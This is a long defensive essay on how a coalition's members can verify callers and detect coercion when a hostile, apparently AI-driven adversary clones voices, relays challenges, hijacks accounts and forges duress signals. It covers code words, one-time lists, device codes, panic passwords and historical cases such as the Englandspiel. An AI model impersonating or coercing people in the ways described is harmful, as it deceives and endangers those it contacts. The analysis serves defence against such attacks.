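The safest answers are memories that were never recorded on a device, such as an odd conversation two members had on a walk without their phones. But neither member can be sure the conversation went unrecorded, because the other may have described it in a message that evening. A member choosing a question should therefore consider what the other person might have written down, as well as their own records.

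Members can also agree on false answers in advance. Suppose the coordinator and the shift leader first met in Leeds, but have agreed to answer "Tromsø" if either asks where they met. An adversary that has found the Leeds train tickets will give the true answer and expose itself. If it learns that the coalition uses false answers, it will avoid saying "Leeds", but it still won't know to say "Tromsø". The false answer is effectively a code word given in reply to a question, and the pair should pick it at random, because the answers Google's users invented were predictable.

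Asking several questions works better than asking one, provided the asker allows for forgetting. Suppose the real coordinator has an 80% chance of remembering each answer and an impostor has a 2% chance of guessing it, all independently. Requiring three correct answers out of three would reject the real coordinator about half the time. Requiring only two would accept the coordinator 90% of the time and the impostor only about once in 850 attempts. If the impostor can use records to raise its chance to 20% per question, it gets through 10% of the time. The questions should concern different occasions, because a single photo may answer all three if they are about the same dinner.

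The asker should also decide beforehand how many questions to ask. Buterin advises asking three more if the other person claims to have forgotten the first answer. This is sensible if the person must then answer most of them correctly. If one correct answer is enough, an impostor who knows one answer in five can keep claiming to have forgotten until a question they can answer comes up, and has a 59% chance of passing within four questions.

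An impostor may not need to know any answers, because it can relay the questions to the real person. While it talks to the shift leader in the coordinator's voice, it can call the real coordinator in the shift leader's voice, ask the same question and pass on the reply. The pause may reveal the relay, but the impostor can blame a bad line. Having both people ask questions doesn't help, because the impostor can relay those too.

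### Forgetting, reuse and members who have never met

Honest people can fail these questions because they forget the answer or because it has changed. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that 74% of Google's users could repeat their answer about their favourite food after a month, but only 47% could after a year. Recent shared events may be easier to recall than an answer typed into a form. But a coordinator who has been awake for thirty hours during an attack may not remember recommending a book, and the shift leader must then either refuse a genuine order or make an exception.

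Each question also works only once, because an adversary listening to the call learns the answer, and an impostor who can't answer can hang up, look for the answer and call again. The shift leader should count a dropped call as a failed check and ask something new next time. Two colleagues who share thirty suitable memories and use three per check have enough for ten checks.

Most pairs of members have no shared memories. A shift leader at site 7 who has never met the coordinator can only ask about the coalition's own business, such as what the coordinator said at Monday's briefing. Dozens of people heard the answer, and somebody probably emailed the minutes, so an impersonator could learn it too.

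## Code words and one-time codes agreed in advance

A coordinator and a shift leader who have never met can't check each other's identity by asking about shared memories, but someone can give them a shared secret in advance. The secret can be random, so that an impersonator can't guess it from old emails or photos. The coordinator and shift leader have to keep it safe and remember to ask for it.

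### One fixed word

In the simplest design, members agree on one word, such as "walnut", and whoever receives a call asks for it before continuing. Anyone who overhears the word can use it until the members change it.

The digital-rights group EFF (2025) publishes a list of 7,776 words for use with dice. One random word from it carries 12.9 bits, so an impostor has one chance in 7,776 of guessing it. That is good protection for a single call, but an adversary can call many people. If it makes 1,000 separate attempts, three or four for each of the 300 members, the chance that at least one succeeds is

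1 − (1 − 1/7,776)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

Two random words give about 60 million possible pairs, which lowers the chance of an impostor guessing correctly within a thousand calls to 0.0017%. EFF recommends at least six words for a passphrase, but a spoken code word can be shorter because an impostor has to test guesses on live people. If members report failed checks, the coalition will notice the attack long before the thousandth call.

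EFF also publishes a list of 1,296 words with at most five letters each. Short words are quicker to say, but a single word from this list provides only 10.3 bits of entropy, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 54% chance of at least one success.

### Words that people choose themselves

These figures apply only to random words. Bonneau (2012) collected nearly 70 million passwords to measure how predictable people's choices are. *The science of guessing*, a paper from the same research, estimates that passwords provide fewer than 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries a few likely guesses on each of many accounts. At 10 bits, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 62% of the time, about five times as often as against one random word.

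Code words may well be weaker than passwords, because people want something easy to say. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* reports what some of the magazine's editors chose. One couple uses a pet name, one family uses a funny story from the father's childhood, and one editor reused a word from school. An adversary that has read the family's messages might be able to guess these, though a stranger would struggle to.

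Some evidence suggests that people can invent good secrets if the secrets are long enough. *Long Passphrases* (2021) tested phrases of seven or more words that participants made up. In 59% of them, every word came from a list of common English words, but guesses built from common word sequences would not have found any of the phrases. A modern language model might guess better than that method. A seven-word phrase is also easy to get slightly wrong under pressure, and the shift leader must then decide whether "the" instead of "a" counts as a failure.

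Two random words avoid this problem and are short enough to learn. *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013) suggests having a computer choose what the user memorises, either the words or a short story in which a person does something to an object.

### Numbered phrases on paper

The main weakness of a single code word is that people use it more than once. A forum proposal for relatives fixes this with a list of twenty random sentences. A coordinator and a shift leader can each keep the same numbered list. When the coordinator calls, the shift leader asks for line 14, the coordinator reads it aloud, and both cross it off. An eavesdropper learns a sentence that neither of them will accept again.

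Two random words per line are enough, and they are quicker to read than a sentence. As with personal questions, a dropped call counts as a failed check, so the shift leader should cross out a line as soon as they have asked for it. Twenty lines allow only twenty checks, however, and an adversary can use them up by making twenty fake calls.

### Military challenge-and-reply tables

Armed forces have long used printed tables to get many checks out of one sheet. Suppose a sheet has 25 rows labelled A to Y, and each row contains the same 25 letters in a different random order. When the coordinator calls, the shift leader gives two letters as a challenge, such as "Delta Bravo". The coordinator finds B in row D and replies with the letter directly below it. If row D begins K, T, B and row E begins R, M, Q, the reply is "Quebec".

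Each overheard exchange gives an eavesdropper the answer to one of 625 possible challenges. After 60 exchanges, a new random challenge has about a 9% chance of repeating an old one, so units have to replace their tables regularly. An impostor also has a one in 25 chance of guessing a single-letter answer, or one in 15,625 of guessing three in a row. A table is therefore weaker per check than a list of phrases, but it lasts much longer.

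### Codes from two devices

Two devices that share a secret can produce a practically endless supply of codes. The paired phone apps described earlier work this way, as do the authenticator apps that many people use to log in to websites. Every 30 seconds, each device calculates

code = H(K, ⌊t / 30⌋) mod 1,000,000

Here K is the shared secret, usually 160 random bits, and t is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The brackets mean rounding down, so the result changes only once every 30 seconds. H is a hash function that scrambles the two inputs into a large number, and the last six digits of that number are the code. Both devices get the same code without contacting each other, as long as their clocks agree. The coordinator reads the code aloud, and the shift leader compares it with the one on their own screen. An eavesdropper can't work out K from the codes, so old codes don't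 help predict new ones.

A Scientific American editor uses such an app with his brother. One asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other reads the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. This checks both people with a single code, but an impostor has to guess only three digits and would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. It is safer for the caller to read all six digits and the other person to answer with the next code, which appears within 30 seconds.

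| Design | Chance per guess | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | What an eavesdropper can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random word | 1 in 7,776 | 12% | The word, until members change it |
| Numbered list, two random words per line | 1 in 60 million | 0.0017% | Nothing, once both people have crossed out the line |
| Letter table, three challenges | 1 in 15,625 | 6% | The replies to three of 625 challenges |
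| Six-digit device code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | The code, until it expires |

These figures don't account for theft. An adversary that gets into the coordinator's phone can copy K and produce every future code. Some authenticator apps also back up their secrets to an online account, where the adversary could steal them instead. A paper list that nobody has photographed may therefore be safer than an app against an adversary that can break into phones or accounts.

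### Replay of an overheard word

Suppose the coordinator calls site 7 from a train on Monday. The shift leader asks for the code word, and the coordinator says "walnut," which an infected phone nearby records. On Tuesday, somebody with the coordinator's voice calls the night shift, gives the same word when asked, and tells them to disconnect site 7 at 06:00. The night shift has no reason to object, because the word is correct.

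The remedy is to accept each answer only once. Members who use lists can do this by crossing out each line after it is used. Members who use device codes also need a rule that nobody accepts the same code twice, because an eavesdropper could reuse it on a second call within the same 30 seconds. Members who use a fixed word would have to agree on a new one after every use, and they couldn't safely do that on the call they had just been checking.

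### Relay from the real person

One-time codes don't stop an impostor who can get the answer from the real coordinator during the call. Suppose an AI posing as the coordinator is on the phone with a shift leader, who asks for the code on line 14 of their shared sheet. The AI says it is looking for the sheet. On another line, it uses the shift leader's voice to ask the real coordinator for the same code. The coordinator answers "copper ladder," and the AI repeats this to the shift leader.

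Device codes are just as easy to relay. The FBI warns that attackers persuade people to disclose the codes that protect their accounts, and advises never sending these codes to anyone by email, text or encrypted messaging app.

As with personal questions, challenging each other isn't enough, but it helps if the two people always do it in the same order. The person who receives the call should challenge first and answer nothing until the caller replies correctly. US Army radio procedure has the same rule, partly to stop an enemy from calling one station to collect replies for use on another. In the example, the impostor has called both people. The shift leader wants line 14 before saying anything, and the coordinator might want line 3. The impostor can pass each question to the other person, but neither will answer first, so the impostor gets no replies to use.

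To get around this rule, the impostor must get a member to call it. It might text the coordinator, "My phone is broken, ring me on this number." The coordinator then expects to answer the first challenge, and the relay works again. Members should therefore dial only numbers they recorded earlier. An adversary that controls the phone network could still intercept a call to the right number, which is one reason to protect the order itself as well as the caller's identity.

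### A genuine speaker and an altered order

Suppose the real coordinator calls over a line the adversary controls. The shift leader asks, "Line 15?" The coordinator correctly answers, "Silver pencil," and then says, "Disconnect site 4." The adversary's software changes "4" to "7", so the shift leader hears "site 7" and reads it back, "Site 7, confirmed?" The software changes the number back, so the coordinator hears "Site 4, confirmed?" and says yes.

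The code showed that the coordinator was on the line, but it didn't verify the order. Reading the order back doesn't help if the adversary can alter speech in both directions. The same problem arises when a code given at the start of a call leads people to trust instructions texted afterwards.

The remedy is to use a code that depends on the order, as the tags and digital signatures described earlier do. A paper list can also provide such codes if each line has a different random word for each possible order. On line 15, "velvet" might mean disconnecting site 4 and "anchor" disconnecting site 7. The coordinator says "velvet", and the shift leader looks it up and ignores whatever else they heard. To change the order to site 7, the adversary would have to guess "anchor". Some bank card readers apply the same idea to payments. The customer types in the amount and the payee's account number,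 and the reader produces a code valid only for that payment.

### "I have lost my list"

"Line 16?" asks the shift leader. "It's in my hotel room, and they've evacuated the building," says the caller. "You know my voice. You have ten minutes." "I can't act without the line," says the shift leader. "Then you can explain to the minister why site 7 is still running," says the caller.

If shift leaders give in to one such plea in ten, the impostor has a 10% chance of success, and the list provides about 3.3 bits of security instead of 26. Adding more random words to each line would not lower that chance.

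A rule with no exceptions solves this, provided it also covers the coordinator and everyone senior to the shift leader. The coordinator should tell members in advance, in person if possible, that nobody will get into trouble for refusing an order that came without a code. Shift leaders can then refuse without judging whether the story about the hotel is true.

The rule will sometimes block a genuine order, so the coalition needs to agree in advance on a procedure for people who really have lost their lists. The coordinator could go to the nearest site, where somebody who knows them in person can use that site's own list to call site 7. The coalition then cancels the lost list, because anyone who finds it could use it.

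Another option is a memorised backup. thinkbroadband's *How to spot a scam* (2025) advises parents who get a message starting "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone" to ask for the family's secret word. This test is sensible because a child who has lost a phone can still remember the word. But if a coalition accepts a memorised word in place of the list, impostors will claim to have lost the list. So the backup must be about as strong as the list, which means two random words that the pair replace after a single use.

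### One secret for everyone or one for each pair

All of these designs work with either one secret shared by the whole coalition or a separate secret for each pair of members. The choice matters when the adversary captures one member's secrets.

| | One secret for all 300 members | One secret per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets to create | 1 | 44,850 |
| Secrets each member holds | 1 | 299 |
| After capturing one member's secrets, the adversary can pose as | Anyone, to anyone | That member to anyone, and anyone to that member |
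| Who needs new secrets | All 300 members | Only the captured member, with each of the others |

With pairwise secrets, the adversary still can't pose as the coordinator to the shift leader at site 7 unless it has captured one of the two. If each member again has a 0.1% chance of leaking their secrets in a given month, a group secret has a 26% chance of leaking that month, and a pair's secret has a 0.2% chance.

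People can leak a shared secret by accident. In one family described in Scientific American, someone suggested a secret question in a group text and a relative immediately typed the answer, so they had to start again. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends a different word for each group, and a new one if anyone posts even a hint online.

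Nobody can memorise 299 secrets, and handing them all out in person would take many meetings. One compromise is for each member to share a secret only with the duty desk at their own site, and for each pair of desks to share one. This takes 300 secrets within the sites and 66 between them. If the adversary captures an ordinary member's secret, it can pose as that member to the desk and as the desk to that member. If it captures a desk, it can send false orders to the 25 people at that site and pose as the site to the other eleven, so desks need better protection than ordinary members.

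### Official advice and what people do under stress

Official and expert advice strongly favours code words. The FBI recommends them for families, and *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), addressed to a US Senate committee, recommends them for close professional colleagues as well. Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, advises people to hang up and call back, but considers a code word agreed in advance better still. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends sharing the word in person or over an encrypted channel and testing each other occasionally. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* reports a similar suggestion by Starling Bank, but cautions that a safe word could be compromised.

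Few people have followed this advice. Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 adults in the US, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026. Although 81% worried about somebody stealing their family's likeness, only 18% had created a family code word. Malwarebytes sells security software, so it benefits from making people worry, but it has no obvious reason to understate the use of code words. The 18% figure doesn't measure how many of them could still remember the word.

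The evidence on whether people remember to ask for a code word under stress is mostly anecdotal and not encouraging. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a caller in May played Deborah Del Mastro, in California, what sounded like her daughter crying and claimed that a drug cartel was holding her. He repeatedly told Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she called her daughter, who had been at work all day. A code word would have exposed the fraud only if Del Mastro had managed to ask for it, and the "daughter" was on the line for just a few seconds.

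Voice-impersonation scams depend on haste. Amit Gupta of the security company Pindrop says in The Standard's *20 minutes of terror AI boosts US voice impersonation scams* that scammers try to create enough urgency that "the victim acts before verifying", and that the voice may need to be believable for only a few seconds. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* reports a study by Fred Heiding and colleagues in which up to 36.1% of 4,100 US adults said they would comply with an AI-powered call from a "relative in distress", or weren't sure. They were predicting their behaviour without the pressure of a real call, so the figure may be too low for a real emergency.

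A control room has some advantages over a frightened parent. The printed form that the shift leader fills in for every order can start with a line for requesting the code, so nobody has to remember to ask. Staff can also practise. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that he and his wife have a code word. He recommends that couples ask each other for it now and then, because people easily forget a word they rarely use. The National Cybersecurity Alliance offers a practice call in which an AI voice may cry or yell at the user. A coalition could run similar drills, in which a caller using a clone of the coordinator's voice demands an immediate disconnection and claims to have lost the list.

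## Signals that a member is acting under duress

Requiring a code doesn't help if someone is forcing the real coordinator to read it out at gunpoint. Checking the coordinator's voice, memories or signature would fail too, because they are all genuine. A kidnapper can also take a member's fingerprint by force. MIT's *On Deniability and Duress* discusses a Minnesota ruling that even the authorities may take a suspect's fingerprint when it controls access to something.

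To reveal coercion, members need a duress signal, a hidden sign, agreed in advance, that someone is forcing the sender to act. (A member who cooperates willingly with the adversary won't send one, which is a separate problem.)

### Adding a sign or leaving one out

In one design, a member who is being coerced adds an agreed sign to the message. A coordinator, for example, might mention "the north gate" only when in trouble. Ordinary messages don't contain the sign, so an adversary can't learn it from them. But the coordinator has to remember a phrase they may never have used and work it in naturally while somebody reads over their shoulder. If they freeze and leave it out, the message looks as if they sent it freely.

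In the other design, every ordinary message contains a sign, and the member leaves it out under coercion. A frightened member has less to remember, and the design also exposes an impostor who doesn't know the sign. However, members must remember to include it every day. A coercer who knows the system will also ask what the sign is, and the member must then lie convincingly. Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe during the Second World War, used this design.

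### The Englandspiel

SOE gave each radio operator a security check, a deliberate mistake to include in every message. Huub Lauwers, who parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941, had to put a wrong letter in the 16th position or a multiple of 16, such as the 32nd. His instructors told him that if the Germans caught him, he could transmit for them as long as he left out the check.

According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, the Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942. They already knew SOE's coding system from earlier arrests, so he gave up his code, but he falsely told them that his check was to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop". On 19 March he sent his first message under German control, without the real check.

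MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was still handling SOE's radio traffic, and its staff noticed the missing check and told SOE. Lauwers had sent 17 messages before his capture, all with the correct check. But Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed the missing check on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed sending an agent but went ahead with a drop of supplies. The delay and the poor supplies convinced Lauwers that London had understood and was deceiving the Germans in return.

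The next agent, Nol Baatsen, parachuted in on the night of 27 March. An informer who knew SOE's password was waiting for him, and Dutch policemen working for the Germans arrested him. Lauwers then refused to continue until Hermann Giskes, the German intelligence officer in charge, promised again that nobody would execute the prisoners.

Another captured operator, Han Jordaan, also left out his security check. London replied by telling him to train a new operator in using the checks and reminding him not to forget his own. The Germans then knew he had one, and he more or less had to reveal it.

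By late October 1942 the Germans were running 12 radio links with London. They sent reports of a growing secret army, and in August they had staged an attack with blank ammunition on a radio station. SOE awarded Thijs Taconis a decoration for the attack, but he was in prison at the time. He had parachuted in with Lauwers. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or "England game". It began to fail after two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943. Giskes ended it on 1 April 1944 with a mocking message on all channels.

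A total of 95 drops had delivered 570 containers and dozens of agents to the Germans. Just before the escape, one camp held 48 agents from SOE and eight from MI6. Giskes's promise was not kept, and most of them died, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong put the operation's full toll at 130 dead and more than 200 imprisoned.

### Why London ignored the missing check

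Some of the explanations concern the check itself. SOE's agents had weak transmitters, and their messages often arrived garbled. A deliberate one-letter mistake is hard to tell from an accidental one, so staff at headquarters had little faith in the checks and judged messages mainly by their content. They also investigated each missing check separately instead of keeping a record for each operator. Suppose interference or forgetfulness spoils one check in ten, independently each time. A single missing check then means little, but five in a row would happen by chance only one time in 100,000.

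The division of work made this worse, because one person wrote down the letters, another decoded them, and the section that ran the agents received a tidied text. Lauwers said after the war that he had also hidden the word "caught" in the parts of his transmissions that the decoders discarded. Nobody can confirm this, because the British burned the telegrams. There is better evidence for the missing checks, since a later head of the Dutch section acknowledged in 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

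Gregory points out in *Communicating with the European Resistance* that MI6 ran SOE's radio traffic until June 1942 and that the handover was slow, so historians may need to reassess SOE's share of the blame. This matters for the early messages that went astray or arrived late. It doesn't explain Blizard's decision in March, because MI6 had passed the warning on. Nor does it explain why London carried on after noting that the check was missing from the telegrams of Gerard van Hemert, whom the Germans captured in July.

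Others have argued that the British knew and sacrificed the agents on purpose, for instance to mislead the Germans about where the Allies would invade. Lauwers believed something like this all his life. But the Allies hadn't chosen an invasion site in 1942, and the air force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on the flights. No inquiry has found evidence of a plan, and Pieter Hans Hoets, who had promoted the theory in a book, later withdrew it. Incompetence also fits the wider pattern better. Van Der Mandele notes that other SOE sections missed signs of captured radios too, and suggests "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred view. In France, a similar deception lasted ten months.

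MI6 also used security checks, and the same Germans captured its agents. MI6 broke off contact when its operator Willem van der Reyden left out his check, and again when the Germans tried to use Peter Niermeyer's radio in October 1942. In 1943 the Swiss police captured a Soviet agent's radio and tried to keep up contact with Moscow. According to the history blog Coldspur, Moscow quickly detected the deception because the messages were in German and used a colleague's code, whereas the agent had always written in English and used his own.

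A duress signal is therefore useful only if the receiver is committed to acting on it. Blizard had to decide what the missing check meant while he was trying to build a network, and if it did signal duress, he had no network. A coalition should write its rule beforehand and give the decision to somebody who has no stake in the order. For site 7, the rule could be to acknowledge the message in the usual words, not carry out the order, and alert another site by a separate route. Nobody should mention the signal to the sender, as Jordaan's case shows.

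### What a coercer can demand

A panic password is a second password that appears to work like the user's normal one but also raises a silent alarm. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner (2008) examine when this protects the user. They assume that the coercer knows how the system works, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and watches what the victim types. The coercer can also demand another login with a different password, or pick a password at random after making the victim write them all down.

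Whether two passwords are enough depends on what the coercer wants. A burglar who forces an employee to switch off an office alarm must avoid triggering a silent alarm even once. Demanding both passwords doesn't help, because entering one of them alerts the police. The burglar's best option is to pick one at random, which fails half the time.

A robber at a cash machine may need to succeed only once. If the panic password makes the machine dispense marked banknotes, the robber can force the victim to withdraw money twice, with a different password each time. One of the two bundles will be unmarked. Similarly, an adversary that wants site 7 disconnected can force the coalition's coordinator to send the order with both codes, and it succeeds if site 7 acts on either.

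Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever somebody enters two different passwords within a set time. The passwords can be entered in either order, so a coercer can't tell from the lock which one was real. This works only if the lock lasts longer than the coercer can stay. An employer or a partner could wait it out, or use the lock to keep the victim out of the account, and an AI system that threatens a member through their phone could wait for weeks.

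A patient coercer will eventually exhaust any short list of panic passwords, so the victim needs an almost unlimited supply. Treating every wrong password as a panic password would provide one, but every typing mistake would then raise an alarm. Clark and Hengartner instead propose a password of five dictionary words. Any other five words from the dictionary signal duress, and anything else produces an ordinary error message. With a dictionary of 25,000 words, the password has about 73 bits of entropy.

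| Design | If the coercer demands another password | If the user mistypes the real one |
|---|---|---|
| One panic password | The victim has to give the real one | Usually an error message |
| One panic password, with a lock | The account locks | Usually an error message |
| Every other password signals duress | The victim gives another panic password | False alarm |
| Any other five dictionary words signal duress | The victim gives another panic password | Usually an error message |

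The last row depends on most typing mistakes producing non-words, which Clark and Hengartner expected but had not tested. They also had no data on how well frightened people could use any of these schemes. None of the designs helps if the coercer can force the victim to request a new password, so for serious uses Clark and Hengartner recommend issuing passwords in person, where nobody can apply pressure.

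### Making the response look normal

If the coercer can tell that a signal has gone out, they may punish the member and demand the real code. The response therefore has to look the same as the response to a genuine order. This is easy for a silent alarm but much harder for an order like "disconnect site 7", because an adversary with access to the network can see whether site 7 goes offline.

Site 7 could carry out the order and quietly raise the alarm. This would protect the coordinator but give the adversary what it wanted. Site 7 could also pretend to comply, as the Germans did with their blank ammunition. Clark and Hengartner examine a similar case, in which a server gives a coerced user false data. The coercer can demand a second password and compare the results. If they differ, at least one is false, so the server would need an endless supply of plausible false data. Clark and Hengartner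 found no general solution. Site 7 would have to keep up its pretence against an adversary that may be running on the machines.

A simpler option is to delay every dangerous order, say by 30 minutes, whether or not it contains a duress signal. During that time, the adversary learns nothing from seeing site 7 still online, and the coalition can send someone to look for the coordinator. But the delay also applies to genuine orders, so an order to disconnect at 06:00 has to arrive by 05:30. After the 30 minutes, site 7 still has to act or visibly refuse. The delay also can't protect a member whom nobody can reach in time.

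### False alarms

Suppose each of the 300 members sends one message a day, and one message in 1,000 contains the duress signal by accident. That gives 300 × 1/1,000 = 0.3 false alarms a day, or about 110 a year. If an adversary coerces two members a year and both manage to signal, fewer than 2% of alarms are genuine. Staff who have investigated fifty alarms and found that all were accidental will explain away the next one, as Blizard did.

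Leaving out a usual sign to signal duress is likely to cause more false alarms than adding an unusual phrase, because people forget things more often than they write an unusual phrase by accident. If members forget the sign in one message out of 50, a coalition that sends 300 messages a day gets six false alarms a day.

Requiring two separate signs would sharply reduce false alarms. If each sign appears by accident in one message out of 1,000, independently of the other, a coalition that sends about 300 messages a day would see both together by accident about once in nine years. But a frightened member who has an 80% chance of managing each sign has only a 64% chance of managing both.

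It is probably better to accept the false alarms and make the first response quick. With about 25 members at each site, a colleague can usually walk over and see whether the sender is all right. If each check takes 15 minutes, 110 alarms a year take about 27 hours of work. Members who give the signal by mistake should not get into trouble, or they will start to avoid anything that resembles it.

### Finding the sign in old messages

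An adversary's AI system that has read a member's mail can look for a sign the member habitually includes in messages. Suppose the member misspells the 16th letter of every message, and ordinary typing errors affect one letter in 100. The probability that three messages in a row would all have an ordinary error there is one in a million. Even if the adversary tests 1,000 patterns, a chance match is unlikely. A human analyst could search for such a sign in one member's mail, but software can do it for all 300 members and then check whether a coerced message follows that member's pattern.

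Duress signs can be random and change each time, so that an eavesdropper without the list can't recognize them. Each line in the numbered lists of code phrases could have four phrases instead of one. The member and the duty desk agree on which column is genuine, and a phrase from any of the other three signals duress. Someone who has stolen the list but doesn't know the column has a one in four chance of choosing the genuine phrase. Members must cut off and destroy used lines, because an adversary could otherwise compare them with recordings of old calls to find the genuine column. The desk should also reject any second phrase from the same line, so that a coercer gains nothing by asking for another.

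The absence of normal mistakes can also be a warning. Rouse (1998), reviewing the memoir of SOE's code expert Leo Marks, recounts that in early 1943 a fifth of agents' messages arrived too scrambled to read, but those from the Netherlands were all readable. Agents made mistakes because they were coding in fear and haste, while the Germans who controlled the Dutch traffic could take their time. An AI system writing for a captured coordinator might also make suspiciously few mistakes, though it could learn to add the coordinator's usual errors.

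### Forged duress signals

An adversary can also fake duress signals to make the coalition distrust genuine members. This is easiest when members signal duress by leaving out an expected sign, since anyone who can alter a message in transit can remove that sign. If the coalition suspended every member who seemed to be under duress, an adversary that controlled the accounts of all 12 site leaders could get the entire leadership suspended a few minutes before an attack.

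After Dourlein and Ubbink escaped, Giskes similarly sent London a telegram in the name of an SOE agent, saying that the two had changed sides and were coming to spy for Germany. When they reached London in February 1944 with the truth about the operation, SOE arrested and interrogated them. A British minister later confirmed in Parliament that the authorities also held them for security reasons from 27 May to 20 June 1944 (Hansard, 1953). According to TracesOfWar, members of a Dutch resistance group killed Frans van Bilsen, who had sheltered the two men, after he came under false suspicion of working for the Germans.

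To limit the damage, the coalition can require a valid code with a duress signal, as the four-column list does, so that an adversary that can only imitate people can't forge one. If an intruder with a stolen list sends one, the coalition still learns that either somebody is coercing the member or somebody else has their codes. In both cases it should stop accepting orders under those codes and send a person to find the member, without treating the member as a traitor. A duress signal should never trigger anything drastic, such as disconnecting the member's site, because the adversary could then use it as a spoofed order.

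## Call-backs, hijacked accounts and signed messages

The shift leader at site 7 can hang up and ring the coordinator on a number they recorded earlier, without having to judge whether the first call was genuine. An impostor can make any number appear on the shift leader's screen, but that doesn't redirect calls made to the coordinator's real number. To intercept the call-back, the impostor must control the coordinator's phone, the number or part of the network.

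The shift leader should take the number from the coalition's printed list, never from the message or the call history. They should ask "What have you ordered?" rather than "Did you order us to disconnect site 7?", because a tired coordinator who has just ordered something about site 4 may say yes. On some older landlines, a call stays connected for a while if only the person who answered it hangs up. British fraudsters have stayed on the line and played a dial tone, so victims who thought they were ringing their bank were still talking to the fraudster. The shift leader can avoid this by calling back on a different phone.

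Impostors may also offer their own second channel. Robert Faturechi, a reporter at the US news organisation ProPublica, says somebody used his name and photo on Signal to question a Latvian businessman who supplies Ukraine's military. The businessman insisted on a video call. The impostor agreed and sent instructions for a "secure" one, apparently a trick to get into his email account. The businessman contacted the real Faturechi through LinkedIn, which exposed the fraud. An impostor also approached a Canadian military official on WhatsApp, and the official phoned the real Faturechi to check.

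Call-backs are slow when many people need them. If each takes three minutes and the coordinator answers alone, calls from the eleven other sites take 33 minutes, and calls from 300 members would take 15 hours. So it makes sense for only the duty desks to call, and for the coordinator to have help answering. An adversary can also keep the line busy, so the manual has to include instructions for the shift leader if nobody answers.

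### Major Remer's telephone call

On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb at his headquarters in East Prussia and seize power in Berlin. One of the plotters, General Paul von Hase, ordered Major Otto Ernst Remer, commander of the Berlin guard battalion, to arrest the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. The order did come from Remer's superior, but it was based on the false claim that Hitler was dead.

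One of Remer's subordinates recalled in the German journal APuZ (1955) that he had become suspicious because he had seen a field marshal in full uniform in an open car, and because of the wording of the order about taking over the government. Remer admitted that he felt uneasy too. The subordinate offered to go to Goebbels and find out what was happening.

In Blaine Taylor's account for the Warfare History Network, Remer met Goebbels that evening and told him that Hitler was dead. Goebbels replied that he had spoken to Hitler minutes earlier, placed a priority call to the headquarters and handed Remer the receiver. A voice asked, "Do you recognize my voice?" Remer did, although he had met Hitler only once, at an award ceremony the previous November. Hitler promoted him to colonel and put him in charge of the troops opposing the coup. The call got through because General Erich Fellgiebel,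 the plotter responsible for cutting the headquarters' communications, had left the line open.

Nazi propaganda later exaggerated Remer's part. The historian Winfried Heinemann found that the battalion took about five hours after the call to reach the plotters' offices, according to Lancaster University's *CWD Honorary Researcher Publishes Article on Hitler Assassination Plot*. By then, staff officers there had ended the coup. Still, the call turned Remer against the plotters, who were counting on the troops he commanded.

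The same check would be worth very little today. Remer relied on a voice he knew from one meeting and presumably from the radio, and anyone could now clone such a voice from broadcasts. Based on the listening-test figures given earlier, a matching voice raises the probability that the caller is genuine from 50% to only about 54%. This also wasn't a proper call-back. As The Independent's *Obituary* of Remer notes, Goebbels established contact with the headquarters, and Remer had come with orders to arrest him. Goebbels could have connected Remer to an assistant in the next room using a voice clone.

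To make a proper call-back, Remer would have had to leave the room, call the headquarters himself from another phone, and ask a question only Hitler could answer. Even then, he would have depended on the army's telephone network, which one of the plotters ran.

### When two channels are really one

A second channel helps only if the adversary needs to do something extra to control it. The devices, accounts, networks and companies behind the apps matter more than the number of apps, which is what people tend to count.

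| Order arrives by | Shift leader confirms by | What an adversary needs to fake both |
|---|---|---|
| Signal message | Signal call to the same account | The coordinator's Signal account |
| Email from a mobile phone | Call to that phone | The phone |
| Text message | Call to the same number | The number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card |
| Email from an office computer | Desk phone on the office network | The office network |
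| Signed message from a laptop | Landline in another building, where a colleague fetches the coordinator | The laptop, and either the landline or the colleague |

If the shift leader reads the order and makes the call-back on the same phone, spyware on that phone could redirect the call to a clone of the coordinator's voice.

Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of controlling the coordinator's email and a 5% chance of controlling the phone line. If the two are independent, the adversary has a 0.25% chance of controlling both. But if both run through one mobile phone, and the adversary has a 2% chance of infecting that phone, the chance of controlling both is at least 2%, eight times as high. A stronger email password wouldn't make the phone less likely to be infected.

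### Genuine accounts in the wrong hands

An impostor can send a message from the coordinator's real account, in the middle of a real conversation. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) reported in February 2025 that several groups aligned with Russia were trying to compromise the Signal accounts of people who interest Russian intelligence. By March 2026, attackers had got into thousands of messaging accounts worldwide, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The attackers had not broken the apps' encryption. Their targets included current and former officials, military personnel, politicians and journalists.

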